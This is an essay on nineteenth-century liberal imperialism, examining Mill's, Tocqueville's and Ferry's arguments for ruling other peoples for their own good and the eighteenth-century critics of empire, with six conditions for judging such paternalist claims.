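# Liberal imperialism and the argument for ruling other peoples for their own good

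## The argument for ruling a people for its own good

Liberal imperialism is the view that a free nation may rule a foreign people without its consent to spread liberty, law or progress. Many politicians and philosophers in Europe and the United States held it in the nineteenth century, and some were famous at home as defenders of individual freedom. The best-known case is the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who spent his career at the East India Company. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him. A paragraph later he exempted "backward states of society", where a despot might rule so long as doing so improved the people.

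Most of the evidence comes from three territories. The East India Company, a British trading corporation with its own army, conquered and governed much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. France invaded Algeria in 1830. The United States acquired the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and President McKinley's *"Benevolent Assimilation" Proclamation* of that year described the American mission there as "substituting the mild sway of justice and right for arbitrary rule". In each case a state with an elected legislature ruled millions of people, almost none of whom could vote in its elections.

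Some contemporaries saw a plain contradiction. Jules Ferry, twice prime minister of France, had championed laws that removed Catholic influence from most French education. He told the Chamber of Deputies in 1885 (some collections date the speech 1883 or 1884) that superior races "have a right because they have a duty" (the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's translation), and that the duty was to civilize inferior races. The deputy Jules Maigne interrupted, according to the transcript in Macmillan's *Listening to the Past*, to protest that Ferry dared to say this in the country that had proclaimed the rights of man.

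Ferry and Mill had a reply, which is the core of the argument. Drawing on the political theorist Uday Mehta, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* explains that liberals believed all human beings share a capacity for reason and self-government. Many also held a theory of history in which that capacity emerges only at a certain stage of civilization. Anyone who accepts both claims can demand liberty in London and defend despotism in Calcutta without contradicting himself, though whether he is right depends on the facts about Calcutta and the despot.

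### The main terms

Paternalism means overriding the will of a person or people for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes the other will be better off. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is a standard example.

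Philosophers developed this analysis for individuals, but a people, unlike an individual, has no single will. A foreign governor who protects tenants from their landlords restrains one group to help another, as any government does, and this is not paternalism towards the landlords. The paternalist case for empire therefore treats a whole people as one person who cannot judge his own interests, and doing so needs its own defence.

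The same entry also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist will hold a stranger back from a damaged bridge only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist may stop him even if he knows. Colonial rule lasted for generations, so to defend it as soft paternalism, one would have to hold that an entire population lacked the knowledge to choose for itself all that time.

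A dependency is a territory governed by a foreign state whose inhabitants have no share in that state's government. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill applied the word more broadly, to Canada and Australia as well as India, but he distinguished sharply between the first two and India. Canada and Australia were colonies of settlement, where people of mostly European descent had come to stay. By Mill's day they ran their own internal affairs, although Britain still decided on war and peace for them. Mill thought India was far from ready for representative government.

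The settlers' self-government did nothing for the peoples whose land they had occupied. Mill praised Britain's liberality in giving the colonists' governments all the "unappropriated lands" behind the American and Australian colonies. Algeria belonged to both types, as a colony of settlement for the French who moved there and a dependency for the Arabs and Berbers who already lived there.

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and government. A state can override another people's will without formally governing them through hegemony, a lead in power large enough to set the rules for others. Mill recognized both forms of control when he wrote that the more advanced nations were coming to hold the rest of the world either in direct subjection or under "complete political ascendancy".

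### Six conditions

The claim that one people may rule another for its own good depends on six things being true:

1. Incapacity: the people cannot now govern itself.
2. Necessity: nothing milder than foreign rule would do.
3. Accountability: the ruler is competent, and someone holds it to account.
4. Improvement: foreign rule does in fact improve the people.
5. Ending: foreign rule stops when it has served its purpose.
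6. Consent: the people agrees to foreign rule, or something stands in for its agreement.

Most of the list is already in Mill. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), read him as allowing despotism only if persuasion cannot improve the people, the ruler aims at improvement by means that achieve it, and the despotism eventually ends itself. Accountability comes from Mill's later book. Critics of empire have insisted on consent, which many defenders would remove from the list.

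The argument fails if any condition on the list is unmet, unless a defender can give a reason for dropping that condition. It also matters which condition fails, because better institutions might make a foreign government accountable, but no reform of that government could justify its rule over a people that could have governed itself all along.

Incapacity is a claim about institutions and habits, so the relevant evidence is what the people ran before the foreigners came, such as courts, taxes, armies and treaties with neighbours. Bad government is not enough to prove it, since plenty of independent states are badly governed and nobody proposes to annex them. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria made a similar argument in the sixteenth century against defenders of the conquest of the Americas, who held that the inhabitants had forfeited their independence by violating natural law,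 for instance through adultery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vitoria answered that no European king's throne would be safe on this principle either. The claim of incapacity fails in the same way whenever the ruling nation could not pass the same test. Establishing incapacity matters because it shifts the burden of proof. Mill thought that those who object to paternalism must make their case when it is applied to a child, while those who favour it must do so when it is applied to an adult of sound mind.

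Necessity is harder to check, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from comparable peoples who stayed independent and from attempts at milder methods, such as trade, schools or hired advisers. Japan, which no Western state colonized, built a modern army, a school system and a constitution within a few decades of opening to foreign trade. Anyone who claims that only foreign rule could modernize an Asian country has to explain Japan. Mill applied the test when his contemporaries called for force against Mormon polygamy. He told them to send missionaries instead, since the Mormons were open to persuasion.

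Accountability depends on who can dismiss or punish the governor, and on whom those people listen to. The condition fails if the only people who can remove a bad ruler neither suffer from his rule nor hear from those who do. Mill thought that responsibility to the governed was the greatest security for good government, and that responsibility to anyone else was as likely to produce evil as good. He observed that British settlers and rich landholders in India could find advocates in the British Parliament and press, but most of the population could not. He wanted trained, permanent administrators in place of politicians. Such administrators might be competent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he never explained how to ensure good government by people who did not answer to the population.

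Improvement seems to be the most factual part of the argument, since historians can count famine deaths, school places and years of life. But a comparison with the years before the conquest can't show whether foreign rule caused the improvement, because independent countries also built schools and railways in the nineteenth century. Under the argument, foreign rule is also supposed to make a people able to govern itself, which is different from making it richer. On Chiu and Taylor's reading, Mill expected an enlightened despot to teach obedience and steady work, then replace personal command with law, and eventually encourage a willingness to resist tyranny. A colonial government that lays thousands of miles of railway but jails people for organizing politically fails by that standard. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, foreign rule also takes away something that wage figures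 don't measure.

Sometimes rule that is supposed to benefit a people plainly harms them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two decades of Spanish rule reduced the indigenous population of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola from 250,000 to 15,000, and Dominican missionaries who saw this happening began to question the whole idea of a civilizing mission.

A guardian differs from an owner in that his rule is meant to end. Mill, in *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, wrote that peoples he called barbarous had a right to treatment that would fit them for nationhood "at the earliest possible period". A ruler would show good faith by announcing the test for self-rule in advance, letting someone else judge the result, and moving local people into senior posts. Adding requirements as the people met them would be evidence of bad faith. Chiu and Taylor ask why any despot would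 work patiently towards his own removal. They find Mill's answer underdeveloped, since it rests partly on the hidden workings of history and partly on faith in disinterested experts.

Paternalism is by definition interference without consent, so foreign rule that a people freely invites is not paternalism. Defenders of paternal rule therefore usually need a substitute for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that contractualist philosophers favour, which is that interference is justified if we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. Another is the prediction that the people, or their grandchildren, will later be grateful.

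Petitions, boycotts and revolts count against a claim of actual consent. A claim of hypothetical consent fails if people who knew how foreign governors tend to behave would refuse them, or would accept them only with a power to dismiss them. The prediction of gratitude is wrong if the grandchildren turn out not to be grateful. In his 1885 speech Ferry quoted his opponents' question about the colonized, "Have they called upon you?", and dismissed it as "political metaphysics". He offered only the duty to civilize in place of consent.

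The six conditions also have to be met at different times. Incapacity and necessity must hold before the foreign ruler arrives, but nobody can observe improvement or a handover until years later. A government that begins such rule is therefore relying on a forecast, usually its own, that both will happen.

### Self-defence, national greatness and profit

Defenders of empire have seldom justified it only by the good of the people ruled. Defence-in-Depth's *Liberal Interventions and the Relevance of Imperial History* (2017) explains that Duncan Bell, a historian of political thought, distinguishes commercial, geopolitical and civilizing justifications. His geopolitical category includes appeals to both safety and prestige, which are worth separating because a liberal can accept an appeal to safety much more easily.

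An argument from self-defence does not depend on the other people being backward. Mill's principle of liberty allows force to prevent harm to others, and a threat from a highly civilized neighbour would justify it equally well. Vitoria rejected conquest as a punishment for sin but allowed force against Indian communities that obstructed peaceful travel and trade, because the obstruction affected outsiders. Mill took a similar view of naval posts such as Gibraltar and Aden. He wrote that their military purpose came first, and he did not claim that Britain was improving the inhabitants. He thought they deserved equal rights elsewhere in the empire as compensation. A defensive justification fails if there is evidence that the threat did not exist or that a smaller measure would have met it.

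Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, made the most candid case for empire on grounds of national greatness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that the French in Algeria were fighting "far more barbarously than the Arabs themselves" and that the occupation did little to bring good government. He still supported the conquest because he thought it would raise France's standing against England and revive patriotism at home. Since his argument didn't depend on benefits to Algerians, showing that they were worse off would not refute it, as it would a paternalist argument.

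Liberal imperialists were quickest to reject profit as a justification for empire. Mill called a country run for its rulers' gain "a human cattle farm", and he thought rulers who did not even aim at improvement were "selfish usurpers". Adam Smith opposed empire partly because he expected taxpayers at home to pay for holding it.

The four grounds can easily occur together, as an invented example shows. A republic seizes a foreign harbour town and puts its own officials in charge of the customs house and the courts. The minister of justice argues that the town's judges take bribes and that a few years under honest officials will teach the townspeople to run better courts. The admiral points to pirates who shelter in the harbour and attack the republic's ships. The foreign minister wants to claim the coast before a rival does, and the merchants expect lower duties.

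All of them can sincerely support the same policy, and they disagree only when circumstances change. The admiral has no reason to stay once the navy has caught the pirates, and the merchants lose interest if trade moves to another port. If the local judges pass the republic's own examinations after ten years, the minister of justice should want to leave, but the foreign minister will not. If the officials stay after that, they are staying for some reason other than the good of the townspeople.

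Real speeches mixed the grounds similarly. In *On French Colonial Expansion*, Ferry connected one policy to economic ideas, ideas of civilization and "ideas of a political and patriotic sort". McKinley told his commander in the Philippines to govern "for the greatest good of the governed" and, in the same sentence, to keep up "the strong arm of authority". Mixed motives are a reason to look hard at the evidence when those who report that a people cannot rule themselves also gain from ruling them. They do not refute the paternalist argument, since a ruler who also makes money might still meet all six conditions.

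### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1757 | The East India Company defeats the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and begins to turn from a trader into a government. |
| 1830 | France invades Algiers. |
| 1858 | After a great rebellion in northern India, the British Crown takes over the Company's territories. |
| 1859–1861 | Mill publishes *On Liberty* and *Considerations on Representative Government*. |
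| 1885 | Ferry defends colonial expansion before the French Chamber of Deputies. |
| 1898 | Spain cedes the Philippines to the United States, and McKinley announces "benevolent assimilation". |
| 1919 | The victors of the First World War write the mandate system into the Covenant of the League of Nations, under which they govern former German and Ottoman territories as declared guardians. |
| 1946–1962 | The Philippines (1946), India (1947) and Algeria (1962) become independent. |
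| 1960 | The United Nations General Assembly declares that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. |
| 1999 | The United Nations takes over the government of Kosovo and of East Timor. |
| 2020s | Plans for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced AI among its members and deny it to adversaries raise the question again, because a few states would hold a lead large enough to set terms for peoples who had no say in the matter. |

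## How liberals moved from opposing empire to defending it

Ferry and John Stuart Mill were defending a policy that some of Europe's best-known thinkers had condemned two or three generations earlier. Older critics of conquest, such as the sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas, had denounced Spanish cruelty in the Americas. The political theorist Sankar Muthu points out in *Enlightenment Against Empire* (2003) that these critics still accepted Spain's larger mission there. In the late eighteenth century, Denis Diderot, Immanuel Kant, Johann Gottfried Herder, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham, among others, attacked empire itself.

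### The eighteenth-century objections

Diderot, who edited the French *Encyclopédie*, made his case anonymously in the *Histoire des deux Indes*, a history of European trade and settlement overseas. The book appeared under the name of the abbé Guillaume-Thomas Raynal, and by the time Raynal died in 1796 it had gone through twenty approved editions and fifty pirated ones. In a passage that the political theorist Jennifer Pitts (1999) quotes in *Liberalism and empire*, Diderot described explorers who land in a country new to them and bury a strip of metal engraved "This country belongs to us", and he asked them why it belonged to them.

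He held that newcomers could take an empty country or settle the empty part of a sparsely populated one, but could ask only for hospitality if the inhabitants occupied all the land. Elsewhere in the book, he urged the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, whom Europeans called Hottentots, to flee the Dutch or shoot them with poisoned arrows.

Settlers could get around the rule, since in practice they decided for themselves which land was empty. Diderot's other argument did not have this weakness. He compared the European overseas to a tame tiger that has gone back to the jungle. Away from the laws and neighbours that restrained him at home, he would do things he would never have risked before. If Diderot was right, officials' good conduct in Paris or London is poor evidence of how they will govern in Bengal.

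In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant limited foreigners' rights to "conditions of universal hospitality", in the translation in Black Central Europe's *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism (1795)*. By hospitality he meant a stranger's right to arrive without being treated as an enemy. The hosts may turn the stranger away if this will not destroy him, and he can stay as a guest only if they agree. Kant complained that Europe's trading states made no distinction between visiting a country and conquering it. In India, he wrote, they had brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, famine and revolt had followed. He thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict European entry.

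Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant addressed the civilizing argument directly. He held that Europeans who wanted land that herders or hunters depended on had to obtain it by contract, without exploiting the other side's ignorance. Using force was unjust, he thought, even if it brought culture to a people considered uncivilized.

Herder, a clergyman and philosopher who had studied under Kant, doubted that Europe was the right measure of improvement. He wrote in 1774 that each nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as every sphere has its centre of gravity. If so, nobody can rank peoples by how far they have come towards French or British manners. He could still condemn what a people did, because he also held to a moral ideal of humanity. He judged Europe by that ideal when he mocked what Muthu quotes as "the grand European sponging enterprise".

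Smith argued for giving up the colonies mainly because of their expense. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that Britain's monopoly of its colonies' trade enriched some merchants, drew capital away from better uses and left taxpayers to fund the wars that protected it. By his figures, the Seven Years' War alone had cost more than ninety million pounds. He concluded that under existing arrangements Britain derived "nothing but loss" from ruling its colonies. He also saw a moral objection, and attributed Europeans' crimes in the Americas and Asia to the superior force that let them go unpunished.

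In 1793 Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, urged the National Convention, the assembly that governed revolutionary France, to free its colonies. "Justice, consistency, policy, economy, honour, generosity, all demand it of you", he wrote in a pamphlet later titled *Emancipate your colonies!* His appeal to consistency was the most pointed, because the French had just claimed the right to choose their own government and could hardly deny it to others. On economy, he argued that a country's trade depends on how much capital it has, so owning a distant market adds no trade.

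Kant and Herder object that empire wrongs the colonized, and their objections hold however rich an empire becomes. Smith's calculation concerns the home country's taxpayers, and it holds only while the colony loses money or the monopoly lasts. A liberal could accept everything Smith wrote about cost and still approve of ruling a foreign people, provided the rule covered its expenses or did enough good to justify them.

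### James Mill's scale of civilization

James Mill, a Scottish follower of Bentham and the father of John Stuart Mill, repeated the argument that colonies caused wars and created well-paid posts for a privileged few in an article for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But he gave up the moral objection in the case of India, and his *History of British India* (1817) explains why.

James Mill had never been to India and knew none of its languages. He told his readers that this was no handicap, since a qualified man could learn more about the country from one year in his study in England than from a long life in India. He was writing against William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta whose translations from Sanskrit had convinced many Europeans that India had an ancient and refined civilization.

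Mill tried to settle how civilized the Hindus were by judging how far their law, government, religion, arts, literature and treatment of women served utility, which for Bentham's followers meant the general happiness. He wrote that a nation was civilized exactly to the degree that it made utility the aim of its pursuits. By this test he placed the Hindus below the Muslims who had ruled much of India before the British, and below the Europeans of the feudal age. Even the poetry Jones admired could count against them, because Mill thought nations write poetry before they learn to reason and took a literature rich in verse as a sign of an early stage of civilization.

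Herder thought that peoples lived in different ways, but James Mill ranked them by how far they had advanced along a single path of progress. On Mill's view, a more advanced nation could claim to know what the others should do next. He had already drawn the political conclusion in 1810, when he wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* that arbitrary government, tempered by European honour and intelligence, was the only kind fit for India.

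Even if Mill's ranking was correct, it did not show that British officials could move anyone up the scale. Nor did a low rank mean that a people could not govern itself, since Indian states had raised taxes, kept armies and run courts for centuries. The ranking was also doubtful. Horace Hayman Wilson, the professor of Sanskrit at Oxford, published a new edition of Mill's book in the 1840s with notes correcting him on many points. Wilson also blamed the book for harshness among the younger British officials in India, many of whom had read it in training. Mill worked for the East India Company from 1819 until his death in 1836. His son, who as a boy read the manuscript aloud while his father corrected the proofs, later built a more careful doctrine on the same idea of stages.

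### Explanations for the change

Belief in progress alone cannot explain the change. Pitts argues that historians who concentrate on Britain have exaggerated the importance of this belief, and the French liberal Benjamin Constant is her best evidence. Constant attacked Napoleon's wars in *The Spirit of Conquest* (1814). He believed in historical progress, as Mill did, but never used it to justify conquering the less advanced. He thought a people's attachment to its inherited laws mattered more than the laws' exact content, so a conqueror who imposed better ones might do harm. He made an exception for practices with clear victims, such as slavery. He also expected men who had grown used to arbitrary power abroad to bring the habit home.

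Pitts explains the change by political circumstances. France had lost Canada and its hopes of a large Indian territory by 1763, and by the Revolution its American possessions had shrunk to a few sugar islands worked by slaves. French liberals therefore had little to lose by opposing large territorial empires. By 1830 France had passed through a republic, the Terror, Napoleon's empire and a restored monarchy, and liberals feared that no free government would last. In Britain they saw a stable rival whose empire had helped make the Scots and the English into one nation. The French army took Algiers in 1830, and in the following two decades the historian and politician François Guizot, who had criticized pointless conquests in 1828, supported keeping Algeria.

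Pitts concludes from this that liberal principles lead neither to empire nor away from it. She is replying to Uday Mehta, who traces liberal support for empire to lasting features of the tradition, including a narrow idea of progress and a disregard for people's attachment to a place. Mehta counts Bentham in that tradition, but Pitts objects that Bentham wrote at length against the French and Spanish empires and wanted Britain to give up its colonies too.

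Muthu takes a longer view and treats the eighteenth-century critics of empire as the exception that needs explaining. Nearly every prominent European thinker in the three centuries before them, and for almost a century after, either favoured empire or took no stand on it. On this account, nineteenth-century thinkers returned to an old consensus in a newer language of race and nation. Muthu compares the critics of empire with the opponents of slavery, who also began as a minority of eighteenth-century writers. Antislavery societies took up those writers' principles and campaigned on them until they won, but no movement of comparable strength took up the case against empire.

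The historians Pitts and Muthu disagree about how large the change was. Pitts writes of a "broad consensus" against imperial expansion in the late eighteenth century, while Muthu describes critics struggling against defences of empire that were still common, which would make the later change smaller.

Others have reason to think the contrast is exaggerated. According to an article from the European University Institute (abstract reproduced on the web page *Diderot beliefs*), the *Histoire des deux Indes* is too inconsistent to count as simply anticolonial, partly because of how it was put together and partly because of Raynal's links to government ministers. Kant had ranked the human races in essays of the 1770s and 1780s. Bentham's pamphlet had almost no readers at first because he had it printed privately in 1793 and it wasn't sold until 1830, according to the catalogue entry for the 1830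 edition.

*Emancipate Your Colonies!* also treated India as a special case. Bentham doubted that Indians of different castes would meet as equals under a declaration of rights, and he suggested that if they had to have masters, the English company might be the least bad. He went further in a postscript to the 1830 edition, writing that as a citizen of Britain and Ireland he still wanted the colonies freed, but as a citizen of an empire with sixty million subjects in India he wished the reverse. James Mill's position on India therefore broke less with Bentham, his teacher, than the pamphlet's title suggests.

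Opposition to empire also continued after the eighteenth century. An admirer reissued Bentham's pamphlet with a dedication to the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, warning him against a war to keep Canada. In France, the agronomist Mathieu de Dombasle observed in *De l'avenir de l'Algérie* (1838) that politicians who thought Algeria harmful to the country kept quiet or said only half of what they thought. There may therefore have been less agreement about empire in the 1830s than there appeared to be.

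All this makes liberals' shift toward defending empire smaller, but still real. Readers in the 1780s and 1790s could find the case against empire in Kant, Diderot and Smith. By 1840 that case was left to minor deputies in their speeches, while Alexis de Tocqueville, the most admired liberal in France, defended empire.

### Tocqueville on Algeria

Tocqueville wrote about Algeria for ten years and changed his mind about almost everything except that France should keep it. He began with two newspaper letters in the summer of 1837, while he was seeking a seat in parliament. Welch notes in *Out of Africa* that Tocqueville admitted in the first letter he had never been to Algeria.

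In the second, available in English as Tikhanov Library's *Second Letter on Algeria*, Tocqueville asked his readers to imagine the emperor of China conquering France. The emperor burns the public records unread, deports every official, from the head of government to the village constables, and then tries to govern a people whose language, religion and laws he doesn't know. Tocqueville said France had done exactly this in Algiers. The Ottoman regime there had relied on a ruling class of Turks, and the French had shipped them to Asia, destroyed the registers and pulled down many of the streets. The new administration couldn't tell which houses and estates belonged to the state, so it seized property at random. It didn't know how to collect the old taxes either, and it extorted money by methods he called "far more Turkish than any Turk has ever used".

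The result was anarchy outside the towns. Tocqueville thought the Turkish government detestable, but it had kept some order and protected the roads. With the Turks gone, the tribes fought one another until many of them gathered around a young religious leader, Abd el-Kader, who promised them a government. Tocqueville's account shows that the French had created the disorder by destroying the existing government, and that Algerians were already building another. A defender of French rule would therefore have been wrong to cite the disorder as evidence that Algerians were unable to govern themselves.

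He recommended that France keep the Arabs divided under at least three or four leaders, because a single leader could unite them against the French. He wanted the French to leave tribal organization and Muslim law largely alone for now, and to buy land from Arabs who, he thought, had more than they could farm. He thought the two peoples might merge into one in time. With patience and justice, he wrote, France could raise on the African coast "a great monument to the glory of our fatherland".

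By 1841 Tocqueville had given up hope of a merger. France began the total conquest of Algeria that year, and Tocqueville, now a deputy, went to see it. The army was fighting Abd el-Kader with razzias, which Middle East Eye's *Alexis de Tocqueville* describes as rapid raids on towns and villages in which soldiers had virtual licence to kill, rape and loot. In an essay written on his return, Tocqueville said that men he respected objected to burning harvests, emptying grain stores and seizing unarmed men, women and children. He disagreed, calling these "unfortunate necessities" for anyone who wanted to wage war on the Arabs.

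According to Pitts, Tocqueville wrote the essay to work out his own ideas and share them with his friend Gustave de Beaumont. It remained unpublished until 1962, so he was not trying to please the public. He opened it by warning that the world would take a French withdrawal as a sign of national decline. His case for the raids therefore depended on France having to hold Algeria, which he thought it had to do to protect its standing.

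Tocqueville could not easily have justified the conquest of Algeria by claiming that Algerians were incapable of governing themselves. In an 1836 essay he wrote that the only just idea of liberty is that every man, presumed intelligent enough to guide his own life, has a right to run it himself. Pitts takes this to commit him in principle to the view that all peoples are capable of self-rule. She adds that he never accepted John Stuart Mill's view that a superior civilization could justify despotism. That makes his support for the conquest harder to defend, because he lacked the premise Mill used to reconcile liberalism at home with despotism abroad.

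Tocqueville instead offered a theory about France. He feared that the French were retreating into family life and money-making, which would leave a centralized state free to do as it liked. Napoleon had known how to unite them with glory, and Tocqueville hoped that Algeria could do the same without a dictator. He wrote to John Stuart Mill that a nation like France must not get used to giving up its grandeur for its repose and consoling itself by building railways. Mill answered that French politicians, including Tocqueville, were feeding the public "low and grovelling" ideas of what makes a nation great. Pitts finds a more basic problem in Tocqueville's failure to explain how a distant war would turn private citizens into active ones, although he usually analysed this kind of social mechanism best.

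Tocqueville himself provided the fullest evidence against French rule. In 1847, after a second visit to Algeria, he wrote two reports on it for the Chamber of Deputies, in response to a request for more troops and money. The reports, reprinted in his *Études économiques, politiques et littéraires* (1866), began with examples of French generosity, such as building mosques before churches in some places and carrying pilgrims to Egypt free of charge. But he also reported that the administration had sacked Algerian towns even more thoroughly than the army had. It had called in title deeds for checking and never returned many of them. Near Algiers it had taken fertile land from Arabs and given it to Europeans, some of whom rented it back to the same families. It had also driven out tribes that had fought on the French side and had not paid them the compensation it promised.

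Muslim society in Africa had not been uncivilized, he told the deputies, only backward. It had a large number of religious endowments that paid for charity and schools, and the French had taken over their revenues. He took figures for the city of Constantine from a memorandum by a French general, Bedeau:

| Constantine | At the French conquest in 1837 | About 1847 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in secondary and higher schools | 600 to 700 | 60 |
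| Primary schools | 90 | 30 |
| Children in primary schools | 1,300 to 1,400 | 350 |

He concluded that the French had made Muslim society poorer, more disordered, more ignorant and more barbarous than it had been before they came. He supported the colony and was reporting a French general's numbers to a parliament that had paid for the conquest. Neither he, the general nor the parliament had a motive to exaggerate the harm. On this evidence, French rule fell far short of the condition of improvement in its first seventeen years.

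Tocqueville responded by asking for better government. He wrote that France owed its Muslim subjects a government that guided them in their interest as well as France's, and did not simply exploit them. It should help them rebuild their own schools and compensate them for any land it took. He warned that if the French treated Algerians as an obstacle to crush, Algeria would become a closed arena in which one of the two peoples had to die. He begged the deputies not to repeat the conquest of America.

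This is the closest he came to sounding like a guardian, though he stopped well short of proposing guardianship. He thought it dangerous to let Muslims believe that France must always treat them as equals. He did not expect them ever to love French rule, so he hoped to make it bearable, and he expected the savings on soldiers to cover the cost of treating them well. He did not set a point at which the French would leave. His committee somewhat reluctantly approved the extra troops.

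Beaumont, who edited Tocqueville's collected works, showed how easily a reader could pass over the admission. In his 1865 preface he quoted the passage on mosques and pilgrims at length but gave only one sentence to Tocqueville's warning against a pitiless policy. He added that nobody would ever propose giving up Algeria.

Amédée Desjobert, a disciple of the free-trade economist Jean-Baptiste Say, had long opposed the whole project. He sat in the Chamber from 1833 to 1848 and published five books against the colony between 1837 and 1847. Sánchez-Mejía (2016), in *Colonialismo y alteridad*, singles out Desjobert and Tocqueville among the voices in the debate over Algeria's peoples. Pitts calls his output "impassioned, if monotonous". In 1837 he tried to explain why a policy he thought ruinous was so popular. He argued that the small group of people who made money out of Africa had great influence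 over public opinion and had won over two much larger groups. The first enjoyed the flattery of conquest and lost nothing by it, while the second was struggling in France and believed promises of prosperity across the sea.

Tocqueville thought national pride was the strongest tie still holding the French together, and that a statesman had to feed it. Desjobert thought speculators were using that pride to make the public pay for their profits. Constant had predicted in 1814 that governments that wanted conquest would talk of national honour, as if a nation lost honour when other nations kept theirs. Tocqueville had no answer to the charge that the empire served a few generals and speculators.

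Events in France also went against Tocqueville. In June 1848 General Cavaignac, who had just been governor-general of Algeria, crushed a workers' rising in Paris. Tocqueville supported the repression and noted the part that officers trained in Algeria had played in it. In December 1851 Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, overthrew the republic in a coup. His war minister, Saint-Arnaud, who had made his career in Algeria, helped to organize it. The coup ended Tocqueville's life in politics.

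## John Stuart Mill on which peoples may be ruled and which must free themselves

John Stuart Mill claimed that the peoples he called barbarous could not govern themselves, a claim Tocqueville had not made about Algerians when he supported the conquest of Algeria. Mill developed this claim into a general doctrine in three works that appeared within about two years. In *On Liberty* (1859), he set out when liberty applies. In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention", published in *Fraser's Magazine* in December 1859, he discussed when one nation may use force in another's affairs. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he explained what a people needs before it can govern itself. He had recently left the East India Company. Sánchez-Mejía notes in *Mill y el imperialismo liberal* (2025) that he had worked there for 35 years and risen to his father's old post, roughly that of an under-secretary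 of state for India.

### Liberty for people who can learn from discussion

Mill told his readers that he based his defence of liberty on utility alone, without appealing to abstract right. By utility he meant "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", so his case for liberty depends on what liberty does for progress.

Mill argued that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that they need discussion to work out what their experience means. Someone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute, and if he is wrong, he has silenced the people who could have told him.

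Mill defended liberty because it helps people learn, rather than as a natural right belonging to everyone in every age, and he accepted that it therefore applies only where people can learn in that way. He wrote that the principle of liberty has no application until mankind "have become capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Before that, he thought, people could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to get one. Akbar ruled the Mughal empire in India in the sixteenth century, and Charlemagne ruled much of western Europe around 800.

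Mill called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that the ruler aims to improve them and justifies his methods by "actually effecting that end". Good intentions and a sensible plan are therefore not enough. By Mill's wording, a despot who tries for decades but leaves the people no better off never had a justification for ruling them.

Mill also held that despotism must end once a people can improve through "conviction or persuasion". After that, nobody may coerce it for its own good. He thought all the nations he was concerned with in *On Liberty* had reached this point long ago. Taken literally, a people would meet this condition early in its development, since people can be open to argument well before they can run a parliament.

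Mill's defence of free discussion creates a difficulty for his argument for despotism. He held that we may act on an opinion as true only if others are free to contradict and disprove it. A ruler whose subjects may not contradict him lacks that justification for acting on his plans for them. Mill could reply that a British governor's ideas had survived free debate in Britain. But he also complained that the British public knew and cared little about India, so its debates were a poor test of ideas about governing Indians. He warned that the wish to impose one's opinions on others is "hardly ever kept under restraint by anything but want of power", and a despot over a conquered people has that power.

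### What a people needs before it can govern itself

James Mill had ranked peoples on a single scale of civilization. His son kept the scale but argued, in the fourth chapter of *Considerations*, that a people's fitness for representative government depends less on its general place in the scale than on "certain special requisites". He thought, however, that a people's place in the scale usually matched how far it met these requisites. The people must want such a government, must be willing and able to do what keeps it in existence, and must carry out the duties it gives them. A people might be unfit because it is warlike and will not obey anyone, or because it is long used to tyranny and obeys too readily.

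In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a later chapter of the same book, Mill admitted that some peoples had already learned the lessons of despotism all too well. He thought they still needed a good despot, because they had no source of improvement of their own. Under native rule a good despot was "a rare and transitory accident", while a civilized nation ought to be able to supply a succession of them, who could draw on everything more advanced countries had learned. He did not expect any nation to reach this ideal, but he demanded that ruling nations get some way toward it. His own example of Akbar shows that India could produce an improving ruler without European help. The case for British rule in India therefore depends on whether Britain in fact supplied better rulers more reliably.

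The two books also differ on when a despot's rule must end. In *On Liberty*, coercion for a people's own good must end when the people can learn from argument. In *Considerations*, foreign rule is legitimate as long as it does more than any other government to help the people to a higher stage. A people might become open to persuasion generations before it met Mill's requirements for representative government. Throughout that period, a despot could rule legitimately by the standard of *Considerations*, but not by that of *On Liberty*.

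Mill said little about how a despot would move people from obeying orders to managing their own affairs. Chiu and Taylor find the best example of how this could happen in his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he praised peasants who own their land or pay a fixed rent. Such a farmer keeps whatever he grows beyond the rent, so he gains by planning, saving and exercising self-control. Chiu and Taylor add that a demagogue would find it harder to mislead people with these habits. Indian peasant farmers, called ryots, had a customary right to stay on their land, but the state, as the great landholder, and its local officials kept raising what they owed. To follow Mill's programme in India, a government would have had to limit its own revenue.

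### Why a civilized people must win its own freedom

In his essay on non-intervention, Mill argued that a free country should not, as a general rule, send troops to help a people rebelling against its own rulers to gain free institutions. He thought outsiders could seldom be confident that their intervention would do the people good, even if it succeeded.

Mill gave two reasons why a people should win its own freedom, though he did not separate them. The first is that a struggle shows whether a people is fit for freedom. He thought the only test of any real value was whether enough of them to win would "brave labour and danger for their liberation". The second is that a struggle makes people fit for freedom, because those who have fought and made sacrifices for their country become attached to it and learn to put its interest above their own. Freedom given to them by others, he argued, would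 have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because a people that would not fight its old rulers would not fight the next general or politician who wanted to be a dictator.

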